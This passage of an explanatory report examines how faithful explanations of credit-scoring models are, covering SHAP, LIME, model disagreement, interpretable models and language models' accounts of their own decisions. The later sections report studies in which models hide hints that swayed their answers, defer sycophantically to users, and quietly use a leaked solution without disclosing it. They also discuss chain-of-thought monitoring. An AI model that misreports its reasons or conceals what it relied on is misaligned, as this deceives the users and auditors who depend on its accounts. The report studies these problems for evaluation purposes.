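Reasons should also stay the same when inputs change too little to matter, such as when a salary is rounded. *Measuring the Fragility of Trust* (2026) tests this by adding random noise to each figure in proportion to its size and recomputing the attributions, with extra weight on the highest-ranked inputs. It also checks whether the prediction stays the same. This check is necessary because the output of boosted trees can jump when a debt crosses a threshold, and a faithful explanation should then change too.

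Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, tested a routine change of data format. A model predicted from US census records whether people earned more than $50,000, and Patel replaced each person's exact age with the midpoint of an age band. Patel made six versions, using three, five or ten bands drawn in two ways, and also reran SHAP and LIME on the exact ages to measure how much their attributions varied by chance. Banding changed age's share of the attributions by more than chance in all six versions for SHAP, but in only two for LIME.

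However, LIME's attributions were 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent between reruns than SHAP's, which made a real effect harder to detect. SHAP's response was also reasonable, because some of the changes to age were large. One version replaced every age between 44 and 90 with 67. Patel proved that running SHAP with banded ages is the same as running it on the original model with both the person's age and the reference ages banded. The order of the reasons barely changed, and the top three usually stayed the same.

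Rerun noise can also determine how many reasons a lender should give. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (Conti, Parafita and Brando, 2026) proposes a way to find how far down a ranked list the order remains reliable. If only the first two places are reliable, a lender that normally lists four reasons has no good basis for ordering the last two, or perhaps for including them.

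### Two methods on one model

Different explanation methods often give different reasons for the same decision. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) named this problem in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Of the 25 data scientists they interviewed, 21 had often encountered it. Almost all of them thought the raw numbers from different methods could not be compared, so they looked at which inputs ranked highest, in what order, and whether each counted for or against the decision.

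Krishna and colleagues turned these criteria into measures. Suppose one method lists missed payments, debt and income, in that order, and another lists debt, missed payments and age. Both lists include missed payments and debt, so feature agreement is 2/3. No input has the same position in both lists, so rank agreement is 0. If missed payments and debt raise the risk in both lists, sign agreement is also 2/3. A supplier could report either 67% or 0% agreement for the same two lists, depending on the measure.

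The researchers applied six explanation methods to models for tables, text and images. They generally used enough samples for the attributions to settle, so most of the disagreement came from the methods themselves. The methods tended to disagree at least as much on neural networks as on logistic regression. On news articles, most pairs of methods had a rank agreement below 0.1. On images, LIME and SHAP agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.90, when both used large segments of the image as inputs. Methods may agree more easily when the inputs are coarser, as with the grouped credit inputs in the FinRegLab study.

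The study also asked 25 researchers and practitioners which of two conflicting explanations they would rely on. They chose SHAP in two-thirds of the disagreements in which it appeared. In about a third of their reasons, they cited a method's theory or publication date, and in another third they said one explanation matched their intuition better. Choosing by intuition favors plausible explanations, and would have led them to the wrong answer in the earlier broker example. Krishna and colleagues report that 86% of responses described arbitrary rules of thumb or no solution, but this figure is based on only 14 people, two of whom suggested measuring faithfulness.

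Later work tries to use or reduce the disagreement. *XALIGN* (2026) treats agreement between methods as evidence that an explanation is not an artefact of one technique, though not as proof that the explanation is right. This evidence is stronger when the methods differ more. Two versions of SHAP estimate much the same quantity, so their agreement mainly shows that the sampling worked. Disagreement may be more useful, because it can point to interacting inputs or to applicants unlike those in the training data. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) lets developers control the amount of disagreement while training the model. This produces a model on which the methods agree, but it does not show which method was right about the original model.

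SHAP may rank debt first and LIME may rank missed payments first without either being wrong, because they average the model's outputs differently. The lender does not have to choose between the two lists. It can answer the applicant's question with the direct test that Bilodeau and colleagues recommend, which is to change one input at a time.

### Two models with the same decision

Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, kept SHAP as the method and varied the model. The study covers 24 public datasets and five models: three kinds of boosted trees, a random forest (which averages many separately trained trees) and a logistic regression. It uses only the cases where all five models gave the same label, on average 68.3% of those tested. For each case, Thackshanaramana ranked the inputs by their SHAP values under each model and compared the rankings in pairs.

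The study made 93,510 comparisons, each between two models on one case. A rank correlation of 1 means that both models rank the inputs in the same order, and 0 means that the two orders are unrelated. The correlation was below 0.5, the study's threshold for substantial disagreement, in 35.4% of comparisons. It averaged 0.68 between two tree-based models but only 0.42 between a tree-based model and the logistic regression. The two models' top three reasons differed by at least one input in 76.8% of comparisons and had no inputs in common in 8.0%.

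A second experiment added neural networks:

| Models compared | Average rank correlation | Substantial disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Linear and linear | 0.83 | 6.7% |
| Trees and trees | 0.72 | 10.0% |
| Neural and neural | 0.55 | 34.4% |
| Linear and trees | 0.53 | 40.1% |
| Neural and trees | 0.51 | 48.8% |
| Linear and neural | 0.51 | 46.9% |

Thackshanaramana concludes that the type of model (its "hypothesis class") determines the explanation. The result for pairs of neural networks fits this conclusion poorly, as Thackshanaramana acknowledges, and probably reflects the randomness of their training. The effect was also much smaller with LIME. The gap between tree–tree and tree–linear agreement was 0.08 with LIME and 0.26 with SHAP. Some of the SHAP gap may come from how the SHAP values were computed, because the study used an exact method for trees and a sampling method for logistic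 regression, and these can treat absent inputs differently.

Differences in the reasons given can still have serious practical consequences. Thackshanaramana examined 200 people in census data for whom boosted trees and logistic regression predicted the same income group. The main reasons were marital status, relationship and occupation for the boosted trees, and education, sex and age for the logistic regression. A reviewer looking for sex discrimination would find a warning sign only in the logistic regression's reasons.

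### The theorem and what it assumes

Thackshanaramana also offers a theorem that more data will not remove the gap. In a linear model, as in a scorecard, inputs have no joint effects, so an input's SHAP value does not depend on the other inputs. A tree-based model can represent interactions, such as the one between debt and missed payments in the earlier example, and SHAP splits each joint effect between the inputs involved.

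With more data, tree-based models should become more alike, but a linear model will converge to the best approximation possible without interactions. The theorem therefore requires at least one pair of inputs to interact in the process that generated the data. If all the effects are additive, the gap between linear and tree-based models disappears.

Thackshanaramana says that virtually every real table with correlated inputs meets this condition, but inputs can be correlated without interacting. For example, salary and bonus can rise together while each affects risk separately. A lender also cannot use the theorem to predict how large the gap will be on its own data. As support, the study reports substantial disagreement in 12.3% of comparisons on a dataset with 4 inputs and 61.4% on one with 856, but the datasets differ in much more than their interactions.

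The larger problem is the phrase "identical predictive behavior", with which the study describes its models. They gave the same label on selected cases, but a label hides the score behind it. Take the four applications from the earlier example, and add a second model in which the effects of debt and missed payments simply add up:

| Application | Risk, first model | Risk, second model | Decision of both at a 35% limit |
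|---|---|---|---|
| €6,000 of debt, none missed | 10% | 5% | Approve |
| €18,000 of debt, none missed | 20% | 30% | Approve |
| €6,000 of debt, two missed | 30% | 25% | Approve |
| €18,000 of debt, two missed | 60% | 50% | Refuse |

The two models make the same decision on every application. Measured against the first application, the refused applicant's SHAP values are 20 points for debt and 30 for missed payments in the first model, and 25 and 20 in the second. The main reason for refusal is missed payments in the first model and debt in the second, and both explanations are exact.

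If two models gave every possible application the same score, their SHAP values would also be the same, because SHAP values are calculated only from scores and references. The theorem's proof relies on this for the claim that the explanations of tree-based models converge as their outputs do. The same reasoning would apply to a tree-based model and a linear one with equal outputs, so a lasting gap between their explanations must come from differences in their outputs. The study's results are therefore compatible with all its explanations being faithful, but they rule out inferring a model's reasons from its decisions.

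A lender has to report the reasons of the model that made the decision, so its letter is not false just because another model would give different reasons. But such disagreement does undermine any claim that the data alone single out these reasons. Thackshanaramana suggests measuring agreement between models for each applicant with a reliability score, the average rank correlation between the explanations of several models that reach the same decision. When the score of four models was above 0.7, a fifth model agreed 89.2% of the time, compared with 34.1% when it was below 0.5. These thresholds come from the same datasets as the results, so a lender would have to check them on its own loans. A high score would also not show that the explanations were faithful.

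### Why correlated inputs have no settled order

Retraining the same type of model can change the reasons given for its decisions. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) simulated a lender with 10,000 applications and five correlated income figures, including salary, bonus and overtime. They trained 25 boosted-tree models on the data. The top reason for refusal varied between models for 43.2% of the 6,602 refused applicants. The most common swap was between salary and bonus, which a refusal letter citing only "income" would have hidden.

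They proved that no ranking of inputs can have all three of the following properties, which they define more narrowly than usual:

- **Faithful:** whenever the model's attribution is larger for one input than for another, the ranking puts that input higher.
- **Stable:** the ranking is the same for every model that training might produce.
- **Complete:** the ranking puts every pair of inputs in order, with no ties.

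The proof starts with two models that training could produce, one in which salary has the larger attribution and one in which bonus does. A complete ranking has to put one of these features above the other, and a stable ranking has to keep the same order for both models. Either order is therefore unfaithful to one of the models. Caraker and colleagues checked the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies each step.

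Correlation makes such pairs of models likely, although it does not appear in the proof. Once a tree has split on salary, a closely related input such as bonus adds little, so whichever input the training happens to use first tends to get most of the credit. For a pair of inputs to be unstable, the two must also be similarly important. Caraker and colleagues found no unstable pairs in a set of 32,581 loans, apparently the one that Pratama and Tseng used. Age and length of credit history were strongly correlated, at 0.86, but age contributed about three times as much.

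Across 77 public datasets, they found unstable order in 52 (68%). They counted a dataset as unstable if the order of even one correlated pair differed from the majority's order in more than 10% of 20 retrained models. The result therefore does not mean that most of the order in a typical list is unreliable.

Keeping the random seed fixed does not solve the problem. Without random sampling of rows or columns, XGBoost, a widely used boosted-tree program, produced identical models whatever the seed. But when Caraker and colleagues trained it on different 80% samples of the same data, the order of 45 pairs became unstable. In a control experiment by Thackshanaramana, XGBoost models with different seeds had perfectly matching explanations, possibly because they too were identical.

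Under the theorem, a lender can report the ranking from the model it uses and accept that retraining may change that ranking. This is the natural choice for a refusal letter, because American law requires the factors that model actually scored. Alternatively, the lender can give up a complete ranking and report salary and bonus as tied, or as a single reason called "income".

Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging the attributions of 25 or more separately trained models. To reduce the chance of reversing the true order of two inputs to 5%, the number of models must be at least

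M = 2.71 × σ² / Δ²

where Δ is the average difference between their attributions and σ is how much that difference varies between models. If Δ is a third of σ, 25 models are enough. If it is 0.15 of σ, the lender needs about 120. Averaging leaves the deployed model unchanged, so the resulting list describes what such models generally rely on, and it may not match the model that refused the applicant. The lender could avoid this mismatch by also making its decisions with the average score of the 25 models. Because SHAP values are additive, the averaged shares would then be exactly those of the system in use, provided that all the models had the same references.

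### The Rashomon set

These experiments all depend on the existence of many good models for the same data. Leo Breiman, a statistician, described this in 2001 and called it the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film, as *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) recounts. The Rashomon set consists of every model f whose error is almost as low as that of the best model f*:

error(f) ≤ error(f*) + ε

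Which models belong to the set depends on the tolerance ε, which someone has to choose. In Thackshanaramana's study, logistic regression was on average 3.5 percentage points less accurate than the best boosted trees, so it belongs to the set if ε is four points but not if ε is two.

D'Amour (2021), in *Revisiting Rashomon*, stresses that models in the set can process the data in substantially different ways. A lender therefore cannot treat one good model's reasons as the only ones the data support. But the differences can also be minor. Li (2026), in *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*, generated 10,000 credit scores from a known formula with four inputs and trained five accurate models on them. In every model, recent credit inquiries were the most important input and length of history the second most important. The two least important inputs, whose true SHAP values were almost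 equal (25 and 24), changed places in some models.

Breiman suggested combining many good models into one, but *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) points out that many combinations may be equally good. It instead studies an input's importance across a whole class of models. For example, a lender could ask whether any model predicts accurately without the applicant's age. If one does, the lender cannot say that accurate prediction requires age.

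### Rudin's case for interpretable models

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, is more hopeful about the Rashomon set because one of its models may be simple enough to read. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues that explaining opaque models, instead of using readable ones, is likely to perpetuate bad practices and could cause catastrophic harm. Any explanation simpler than the model must differ from it on some inputs, as Li also notes, and the reader usually cannot tell which. This is a strong objection to LIME's approximations. Exact SHAP values for boosted trees are correct by their own definition, but readers may draw the wrong conclusions from them.

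Lending data contain a lot of noise, because whether someone repays a loan depends partly on later events, such as illness or redundancy, that no application can record. Many models will then predict about equally well, since none can predict the part left to chance. Rudin's *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) adds that noise pushes developers towards simpler models anyway, though the effect may be weaker for problems with little noise.

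Rudin infers that when many models have low error, a simple one probably exists among them. Simple functions can often approximate complicated ones closely, so if the complicated models with low error fill a large enough region of the space of possible models, that region is likely to contain a simple model as well. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) measures the size of this region, called the Rashomon set, and says that sparser and more transparent models "may all live within the same large Rashomon set". A simple model is therefore likely under these conditions, but not guaranteed for a particular lender's data.

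*The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), which Rudin co-wrote, says that most people who use machine learning never try to build an interpretable model. It concludes that for high-stakes decisions they should always aim for an interpretable model as accurate as the black box, and that a black box is probably never necessary. A lender can act on this advice without accepting the whole argument, by building the best interpretable model it can and comparing it with the black box.

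### How much accuracy an interpretable model costs

Published comparisons have produced conflicting results. The table combines results from Thackshanaramana, Krishna and colleagues, Pratama and Tseng, and the FinRegLab study by Blattner and colleagues.

| Data | Measure | Logistic regression | Boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 public datasets, average | Correct predictions | 79.2% | 82.3% to 82.7% |
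| COMPAS, records of criminal defendants | Correct predictions | 84% | 83% |
| German Credit | Correct predictions | 74% | 69% |
| Pratama and Tseng's loan applications | Correct predictions | 84.0% | 93.4% |
| FinRegLab's credit-card applicants | Defaulter ranked as riskier than a non-defaulter | 82% | 87% |

The German Credit result comes from only 200 test cases, so the five-point difference is ten people. In the FinRegLab study, the boosted trees also had far more inputs than the logistic regression, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of model type. The gap that Pratama and Tseng found is too large to dismiss, and a lender with similar data would make more than twice as many mistakes with logistic regression.

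These figures probably overstate how much is lost by choosing an interpretable model, because they do not include generalised additive models, which can fit a curve to each input. They also leave out tabular foundation models, which are neural networks trained in advance on many tables so that they can make predictions on a new one with little or no further training. A lender considering either type would have to test it on the same past loans and inputs as the other models in its own comparison.

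Li goes further than Rudin, arguing that good explanations can improve accuracy. In Li's system, one language-model agent writes explanations, another uses them to make predictions, and a third revises the instructions when the explanations and predictions are inconsistent. Li reports better predictions of customer churn, patient survival and clicks on a video platform. Li uses "faithfulness" to mean that an explanation matches the true relationships in the data. Better predictions are some evidence of that, but they do not show that an explanation matches what the model did.

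### Limits of interpretable models

An accurate interpretable model may be too large to understand as a whole. An additive model with 40 inputs has 40 curves, and a developer might also want to add interactions between some of the 780 possible pairs of inputs. A clerk could still reproduce any single decision by reading a value off each curve and adding the values, whereas nobody could reproduce a decision from 500 trees by hand. But nobody could keep the whole rule in mind, so people could miss a strange combination of effects even though every part was visible.

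The weights can also mislead when inputs overlap. Suppose a scorecard adds 3 risk points for every €1,000 of total debt and subtracts 1 for every €1,000 of credit-card debt. A reader may conclude that card debt makes an applicant safer. But another €1,000 on the card also raises total debt, so the applicant's risk score rises by 2 points. The lasso, a common technique that shortens a model by setting some weights to zero, causes a different misunderstanding. As Caraker and colleagues explain, it keeps one of several closely correlated inputs and drops the rest. If it keeps salary and drops bonus, the scorecard does not use bonuses, but that does not show that bonuses are irrelevant to repayment.

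An interpretable scorecard shows exactly how the lender reached its decision, but another equally accurate scorecard might have given the applicant a different main reason. Even two linear models disagreed substantially in 6.7% of Thackshanaramana's comparisons.

The case for interpretable models is weakest for general language tasks. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) makes its argument mainly for noisy data in tables, where each column already has a meaning. A letter explaining a gap in employment has no columns, and no model with a rule short enough to follow can read such letters as well as a large language model does. The lender could use the language model to extract a few facts, such as the length of the gap and its cause, and a scorecard to make the decision. Staff could check each fact against the letter, and the scorecard would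 show how many points each fact added. But the decision would leave out anything else in the letter that might have mattered, and the lender still would not know why the language model had recorded "illness" instead of "dismissal".

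## Language models' own accounts of their decisions

Unlike the scorecard and the boosted trees, a language model can reply when asked why it recorded "illness" instead of "dismissal", and it almost always does so fluently and within seconds. But the reply is new text, and nothing in the way the model generates text guarantees that it describes what caused the earlier output. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that such self-explanations are unlikely to reflect genuine introspection. Other experiments from 2026 show that these explanations still contain some information about the model, though how much depends heavily on the kind of text.

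### How each kind of text arises

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on the prompt, the file and everything the model has written so far. A chain of thought can therefore influence the answer that follows it, but an explanation that the lender requests after the model has written its decision cannot have influenced that decision.

Citations and reason codes can also look like explanations. A system may search the lender's policies and records, add the documents it finds to the prompt, and cite them in the reply. It may also require the model to fill in a structured field, like the nine reason codes in Agarwal and colleagues' mortgage experiment.

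| Text | What produces it | What ties it to the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | The model, before it answers | The answer can depend on it, but may depend on it very little |
| Explanation requested afterwards | The same model or another one, after the answer | The writer has the file and the answer to work from |
| Citation of a retrieved document | A search step finds the document; the model or a later matching step attaches the reference | The document was available when the model answered, or at least when the matching step ran |
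| Structured reason field | The model, usually choosing from a fixed list | Software can reject codes that are not on the list; the decision can depend on the field only if the field comes first |

Experiments can test how much an answer depends on the chain of thought. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes how Lanham and colleagues cut short the reasoning of Claude models or inserted mistakes into it, then checked whether the answer changed. The effect varied substantially between tasks. Easy decisions may need no written reasoning, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model can do far more without it than earlier models could. If model C would refuse an application without writing anything first, any reasoning it does write before the refusal may have little effect on the decision.

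A lender that wants the decision to depend on the reason codes can put the reason-code field before the decision in its template, though this may also change the decisions. *From Plausible to Actionable* cites experiments in which asking a language model for an explanation made its answers less accurate, so the lender should measure accuracy with the template it will use for real applicants. The paper also notes that both the answer and the self-explanation can vary between runs on the same input, so a single run is weak evidence of faithfulness.

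### The planted-hint test

Nobody can list all the true reasons for a model's answer, but a tester can add one and see whether the model's account includes it. A lender could do this with model C in four steps:

1. Choose 200 files that the model approves.
2. Add a line to each that hints at the opposite decision, such as "The branch manager expects this one to be refused."
3. Run the model again and keep the files that it now refuses.
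4. Read the accounts for those files and count how many give the manager's opinion as an influence.

If the outcome switches for 40 files and the model's accounts mention the manager's opinion for 10 of them, the score is 25%. The other 160 files don't count because the hint did not change their outcome.

*CRoS* (2026) uses the same design for questions with a known answer. It starts with questions that the model gets right and hints at a wrong answer, so a switch is unlikely to be an ordinary error. The questions are open-ended, so the hinted answer is hard to reach by guessing. Loan decisions have only two outcomes, so more of the switches will be accidental. If 8 of the 200 files would have switched on a rerun without the hint, about 8 of the 40 accounts may correctly omit the hint.

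In 2023, Turpin and colleagues added biasing features to prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. These features shifted the models' answers, but the chains of thought did not mention them. In 2025, Chen and colleagues put six kinds of hint in multiple-choice questions for two reasoning models, which are trained to write a long chain of thought before answering. When a hint had influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The unfaithful chains of thought, which left out the hint, were longer than the faithful ones, so length was not a sign of faithfulness.

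Young then tested the same six kinds of hint on 12 models with downloadable weights, using 498 questions. The hints influenced 10,276 answers. Models acknowledged the hint in between 39.7% (ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash) and 89.9% (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale) of their influenced answers. This rate depended more on a model's family and training than on its size. It averaged only 53.9% for hints that appeal to sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user. In a loan file, a broker's covering note or a manager's comment could act as such a hint.

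Differences of a few points between two models' scores mean little, because the scores depend on a judgment about what counts as acknowledging a hint. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall acknowledgment rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. The type of hint can affect the rate much more. In a logic-puzzle experiment that Young cites, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

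Young also searched the texts for words that referred to the hint and found them in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young takes this as a sign that the models recognise the hint's influence and suppress mention of it in their answers. The difference may instead arise because final answers are usually much shorter, and because a chain of thought can repeat a hint without indicating that it had any effect. Either way, a lender that stores only the final answer would lose most of the references to the hint.

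Better models do not necessarily write more revealing reasoning. In tests from September 2026, OpenAI made controlled changes to a task, such as adding a hint, and had a second model judge from the chain of thought whether the change had influenced the answer. Across OpenAI's wider set of tests, these judgements were less accurate for GPT-6 Astra than for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, mainly because Astra wrote shorter chains of thought and more often left them empty or nearly empty.

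Longer reasoning closed most of that gap, but not in a test that added a patient's opinion to health questions. The opinion shifted Astra's answers, but its chain of thought gave what looked like an independent rationale. Astra's final answers acknowledged the opinion more often than Sol's did. A lender therefore has reason to keep both the reasoning and the answer.

A hint test checks only whether a model reports the influence that the tester planted. A model could acknowledge every comment from a branch manager and still not mention that the applicant's neighbourhood affected its decision. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) object in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that hints change stronger models' answers less often, which leaves fewer switched answers to score. They propose testing self-explanations on ordinary cases instead.

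### Predicting the model's other decisions

To measure simulatability, Mayne and colleagues took real records from seven public datasets, on subjects such as heart disease, staff turnover and income, and turned them into short descriptions. They then formed 7,000 pairs of similar cases, generally differing in no more than two features. Each of 18 models answered and explained the first case. Five other language models, acting as observers, predicted its answer to the second case, once without the explanation and once with it. The score is

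gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If an observer is right 70% of the time without explanations and 80% with them, the gain is one third, because the error rate falls from 30% to 20%.

The gain was positive for all 18 models, ranging from 11% to 36.5%. The observers' accuracy rose by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. Some of the remaining errors, but not most, were unavoidable because the models' own answers varied between runs. For Qwen3-32B, the measured gain was 35.6%, compared with 77.8% for an observer who always knew the model's most likely answer.

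Despite these averages, in about 15% of cases for the weakest models and 7% for the strongest, all five observers made the wrong prediction after reading the explanation. In one example, a self-driving car would hit four men if it carried straight on, or four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to carry straight on, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and women, the model chose to swerve.

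A lender would worry if a model cited low debt when approving a man, then refused a woman with the same debt. But in most of the cases Mayne and colleagues analysed, the features most closely linked to misleading explanations were not protected characteristics. For income predictions, they were education and occupation, while sex and race made no difference.

Mayne and colleagues also replaced each self-explanation with one from a model of a different family that had given the same answer. The gains fell from 30–36% to 28–33%. They see the difference of 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. This counts against dismissing self-explanations as invention, but about nine tenths of the benefit came from information that another capable model could supply without access to the first model's workings.

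*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* compares kinds of explanation on a reading task. Three small models answered questions about Wikipedia passages, and an observer model predicted their answers to other questions about the same passages. One kind of explanation, a verbalised attribution, stated in words which sentence or word had most influenced the answer. The attribution method identified this by altering parts of the passage.

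| Explanation given to the observer | Change in correct predictions, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Chain of thought | +18.4 to +24.0 |
| Most influential sentence, in a fixed template | +9.9 to +16.9 |
| Self-explanation requested after the answer | +2.8 to +4.5 |
| Attributed evidence, rewritten fluently by a language model | +1.7 to +2.4 |
| Most influential word, in a fixed template | −1.1 to +0.6 |

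The fluent rewrite was much less useful than a template that quoted the sentence. A lender that uses a language model to polish its reasons for refusal may lose information in the same way.

The chain of thought helped far more than the alternatives, but much of its benefit was not specific to the model that wrote it. Llama-3-8B's reasoning improved predictions of its own answers by 24.0 points and of the other two models' answers by an average of 18.2 points. In one case, the model wrote that the passage described an Office of Western Medicine, not the Office of Eastern Medicine in the question. That helps an observer predict any careful reader's answer, so a large gain on this task is only partial evidence that the reasoning describes how a particular model reached its decision.

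### Self-explanations that a lender can check

A lender can check a self-explanation more directly by asking the model for a counterfactual, an edit to the application just large enough to turn the refusal into an approval. The lender then submits the edited application as a new case, and if the model refuses again, the explanation was wrong.

Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, tested counterfactual self-explanations from ten models in two families, with about 1 billion to more than 70 billion weights. Each model classified whether film reviews were positive and whether one sentence followed from another, then edited each text to try to reverse its own classification and classified the edited text. Kalyvas and colleagues define faithfulness as the share of edits that reversed the classification. This share rose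 by about 12 percentage points with each doubling of model size.

This trend cannot continue for long, because the range already covers about six doublings and the share cannot exceed 100%. Using a different measure, Mayne and colleagues found that faithfulness tended to rise with size in two open model families but showed no clear trend among proprietary models. A lender choosing between large hosted models therefore cannot assume that the bigger one gives more faithful explanations.

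Kalyvas and colleagues tried a popular prompt that has models identify the key evidence before editing it. The edits, which served as explanations, became smaller and overlapped more with passages that people had marked as important, but they reversed the model's judgement less often. A loan officer would probably have preferred these explanations even though they were less faithful.

Like any counterfactual, an edit that changes the decision may still be larger than necessary or impossible for the applicant to carry out.

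### Training models to report their influences

Developers can also train a model to write more faithful reasoning. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) ran models on questions with and without a hint, such as a note that a Stanford professor favours a certain answer. A second model read the reasoning from the hinted version and predicted what the first would have answered without the hint. Training rewarded reasoning that led to a correct prediction. When the prediction was wrong, the first model rewrote its reasoning to state the hint's influence, and the rewrite became a training example.

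On one dataset, the share of hint-influenced answers that the second model could detect rose from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%. Hase and Potts report an overall improvement of 35 points on a score that combines detection with avoiding false alarms.

They also trained models on ordinary variations of a question, such as asking about a different mineral or replacing "most" with "least", but this raised the accuracy of predictions by only about 2 points. On two of the four datasets, even that small gain came from the model's answers becoming more predictable, not from more informative reasoning. Training on one kind of question did not improve results on the other. A supplier could therefore report an excellent score on hints for a model that explains its everyday decisions no better than before.

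Training helped less with hints against an answer than with hints in favour of one. The combined score rose from 53% to 57% for hints against, and from 34% to 72% for hints in favour. Credit refusals often depend on evidence against the applicant, so a lender should include both kinds of hint in its own test.

The training makes a model report its deference without making it less deferential. In one example, a user asks whether it was wrong to eat their husband's last donut and suggests that it was not. The trained model reasons that the act was inconsiderate and that it would normally answer yes. It then writes, "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective", and answers no. This is a great improvement for an auditor, who can now see the deference, but the answer is as unreliable as before.

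### Language models that explain another model

A lender might keep its boosted trees and use a language model only to write the explanations. Geng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools*, tested two versions of this arrangement on consumer loans with 24 inputs. They used GPT-4-turbo, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all now well behind the strongest models.

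In the first version, the language model received the correct ranking of inputs and had to return it. All 1,500 lists for a logistic regression had the right inputs in the right order, as did 1,499 of the 1,500 lists for boosted trees. In the remaining list, Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed "delinquencies in past 2 years" to "past 2 months".

In the second version, the language model saw the applicant's data, the predicted risk and the actual outcome of the loan, but no ranking. It had to name the four inputs that mattered most. The table shows the average share of those four that matched the reference. The reference was SHAP for the boosted trees and the weighted inputs for the logistic regression. Picking four of the 24 inputs at random would match 17% on average.

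| | Logistic regression | Boosted trees |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | 6% to 20% | 10% to 23% |
| Two worked examples | 18% to 52% | 20% to 38% |

Without examples, some of the language models did worse than chance. Geng and colleagues suggest that these language models relied on general ideas about credit risk, which may be sensible but may differ from what the particular credit model had learned. Two examples helped more with the logistic regression, whose weights are the same for everyone, than with the boosted trees, where an input's effect can depend on the other inputs.

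The lists also show that a valid format does not guarantee accurate content. When GPT-4-turbo ranked all 24 inputs for the boosted trees without examples, it returned 500 complete lists with no invented or repeated names. On average, its top five matched 23% of the reference's top five, compared with the 21% expected from guessing. Software that checks only whether a reason field contains a permitted code would have passed every list.

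Geng and colleagues conclude that language models should present attributions calculated by another method and should not replace that method. Their near-perfect result covers only ranked lists, not statements about whether an input raised or lowered the risk. The paragraph in Pratama and Tseng's example got this direction wrong. A lender that wants full sentences should have software compare each stated direction with the attributions before the letter is sent.

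### What a citation shows

Suppose model C refuses a loan to a small firm and cites clause 7 of the lender's policy, which excludes firms less than two years old. The lender can check its logs to confirm that clause 7 was in the prompt. It can also read the clause and check when the firm registered to confirm that the policy supports a refusal. But the model may have refused because of the firm's overdraft and cited clause 7 because it also applied. To find out, the lender has to remove the clause and run the file again, several times if the answers vary. If the model still refuses, clause 7 was not necessary for the refusal, although another document may have stated the same rule.

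A missing citation is equally hard to interpret. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes coding tasks in which the files already contained a copy of the solution, for example in an earlier version that someone had reversed. In 70.1% of cases, Mythos 5.1 made substantial use of this solution without telling the user. The sample was small, and copying code is very different from assessing a loan, but the result makes it unsafe to assume that a model ignored a document it did not cite. If an applicant's file contains an old medical letter that the lender may not consider, the lender should remove the letter before the model reads the file.

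Citations can also be chosen by measuring influence instead of by the model itself. For example, the sentence template in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* names the sentence that affected the answer most when altered. That made it more useful to the observer than a self-explanation requested afterwards, but finding the sentence took many extra runs for each answer.

### How much of the reasoning a lender can see

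A lender that runs a model with downloadable weights on its own computers can record everything the model writes. With a hosted model, the supplier decides whether to return the raw chain of thought, a summary or only the answer. Young obtained the raw reasoning of several open-weight models through a hosting service. OpenAI describes much tighter access to its own models. Apollo Research, an outside safety tester, could see GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought for two days of a three-day test. It had no access to GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning, so it used the older GPT-5.5 for comparison. An ordinary customer is unlikely to get more access than Apollo did.

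Summarizing a model's raw reasoning can remove information. An accurate summary may still omit the one sentence about the branch manager's opinion. Hint-test scores for raw reasoning therefore do not apply to summaries, and a lender that will see only summaries should run the test on those. Results also depend on the model's settings. OpenAI found that at medium reasoning effort, Astra's chains of thought were much shorter than Sol's, and a monitor did worse on almost all the tests when it read Astra's.

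### Keeping the reasoning on file

When an applicant contests a refusal, the stored reasoning text may be all the lender has left from the original run. Intact logs prove that the model generated the text from the applicant's file on the recorded date, but not that the reasons in the text caused the refusal. The lender therefore cannot rely on the text alone to identify the factors "actually considered or scored", which American law requires it to give.

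A mention in a model's account is better evidence than an omission. If the account refers to an applicant's neighbourhood, an auditor has good reason to change the neighbourhood and run the file again. The change may make no difference, since a model can also report an influence that had no effect. The auditor learns very little if the account doesn't mention the neighbourhood, because models have often left out hints that changed their answers.

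A model's stored reasoning can be most useful when it contains a factual mistake. Suppose the reasoning refers to two missed payments in March, but the bank statement shows that the applicant paid on time. The lender can then see that the application deserves a fresh decision, even though nobody may ever know whether the model would have approved the loan if it had read the statement correctly.

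## Reading a language model's internal activity

Because a model's written account can leave out what drove its answer, researchers have also tried to read the calculations that produce the text. A language model computes a long list of numbers, called an activation, for each token. Each layer updates the numbers in the list, and the model uses the final version to choose the next token. A model with 60 layers and 5,000 numbers per list produces 1.5 billion numbers while reading a 5,000-token loan file.

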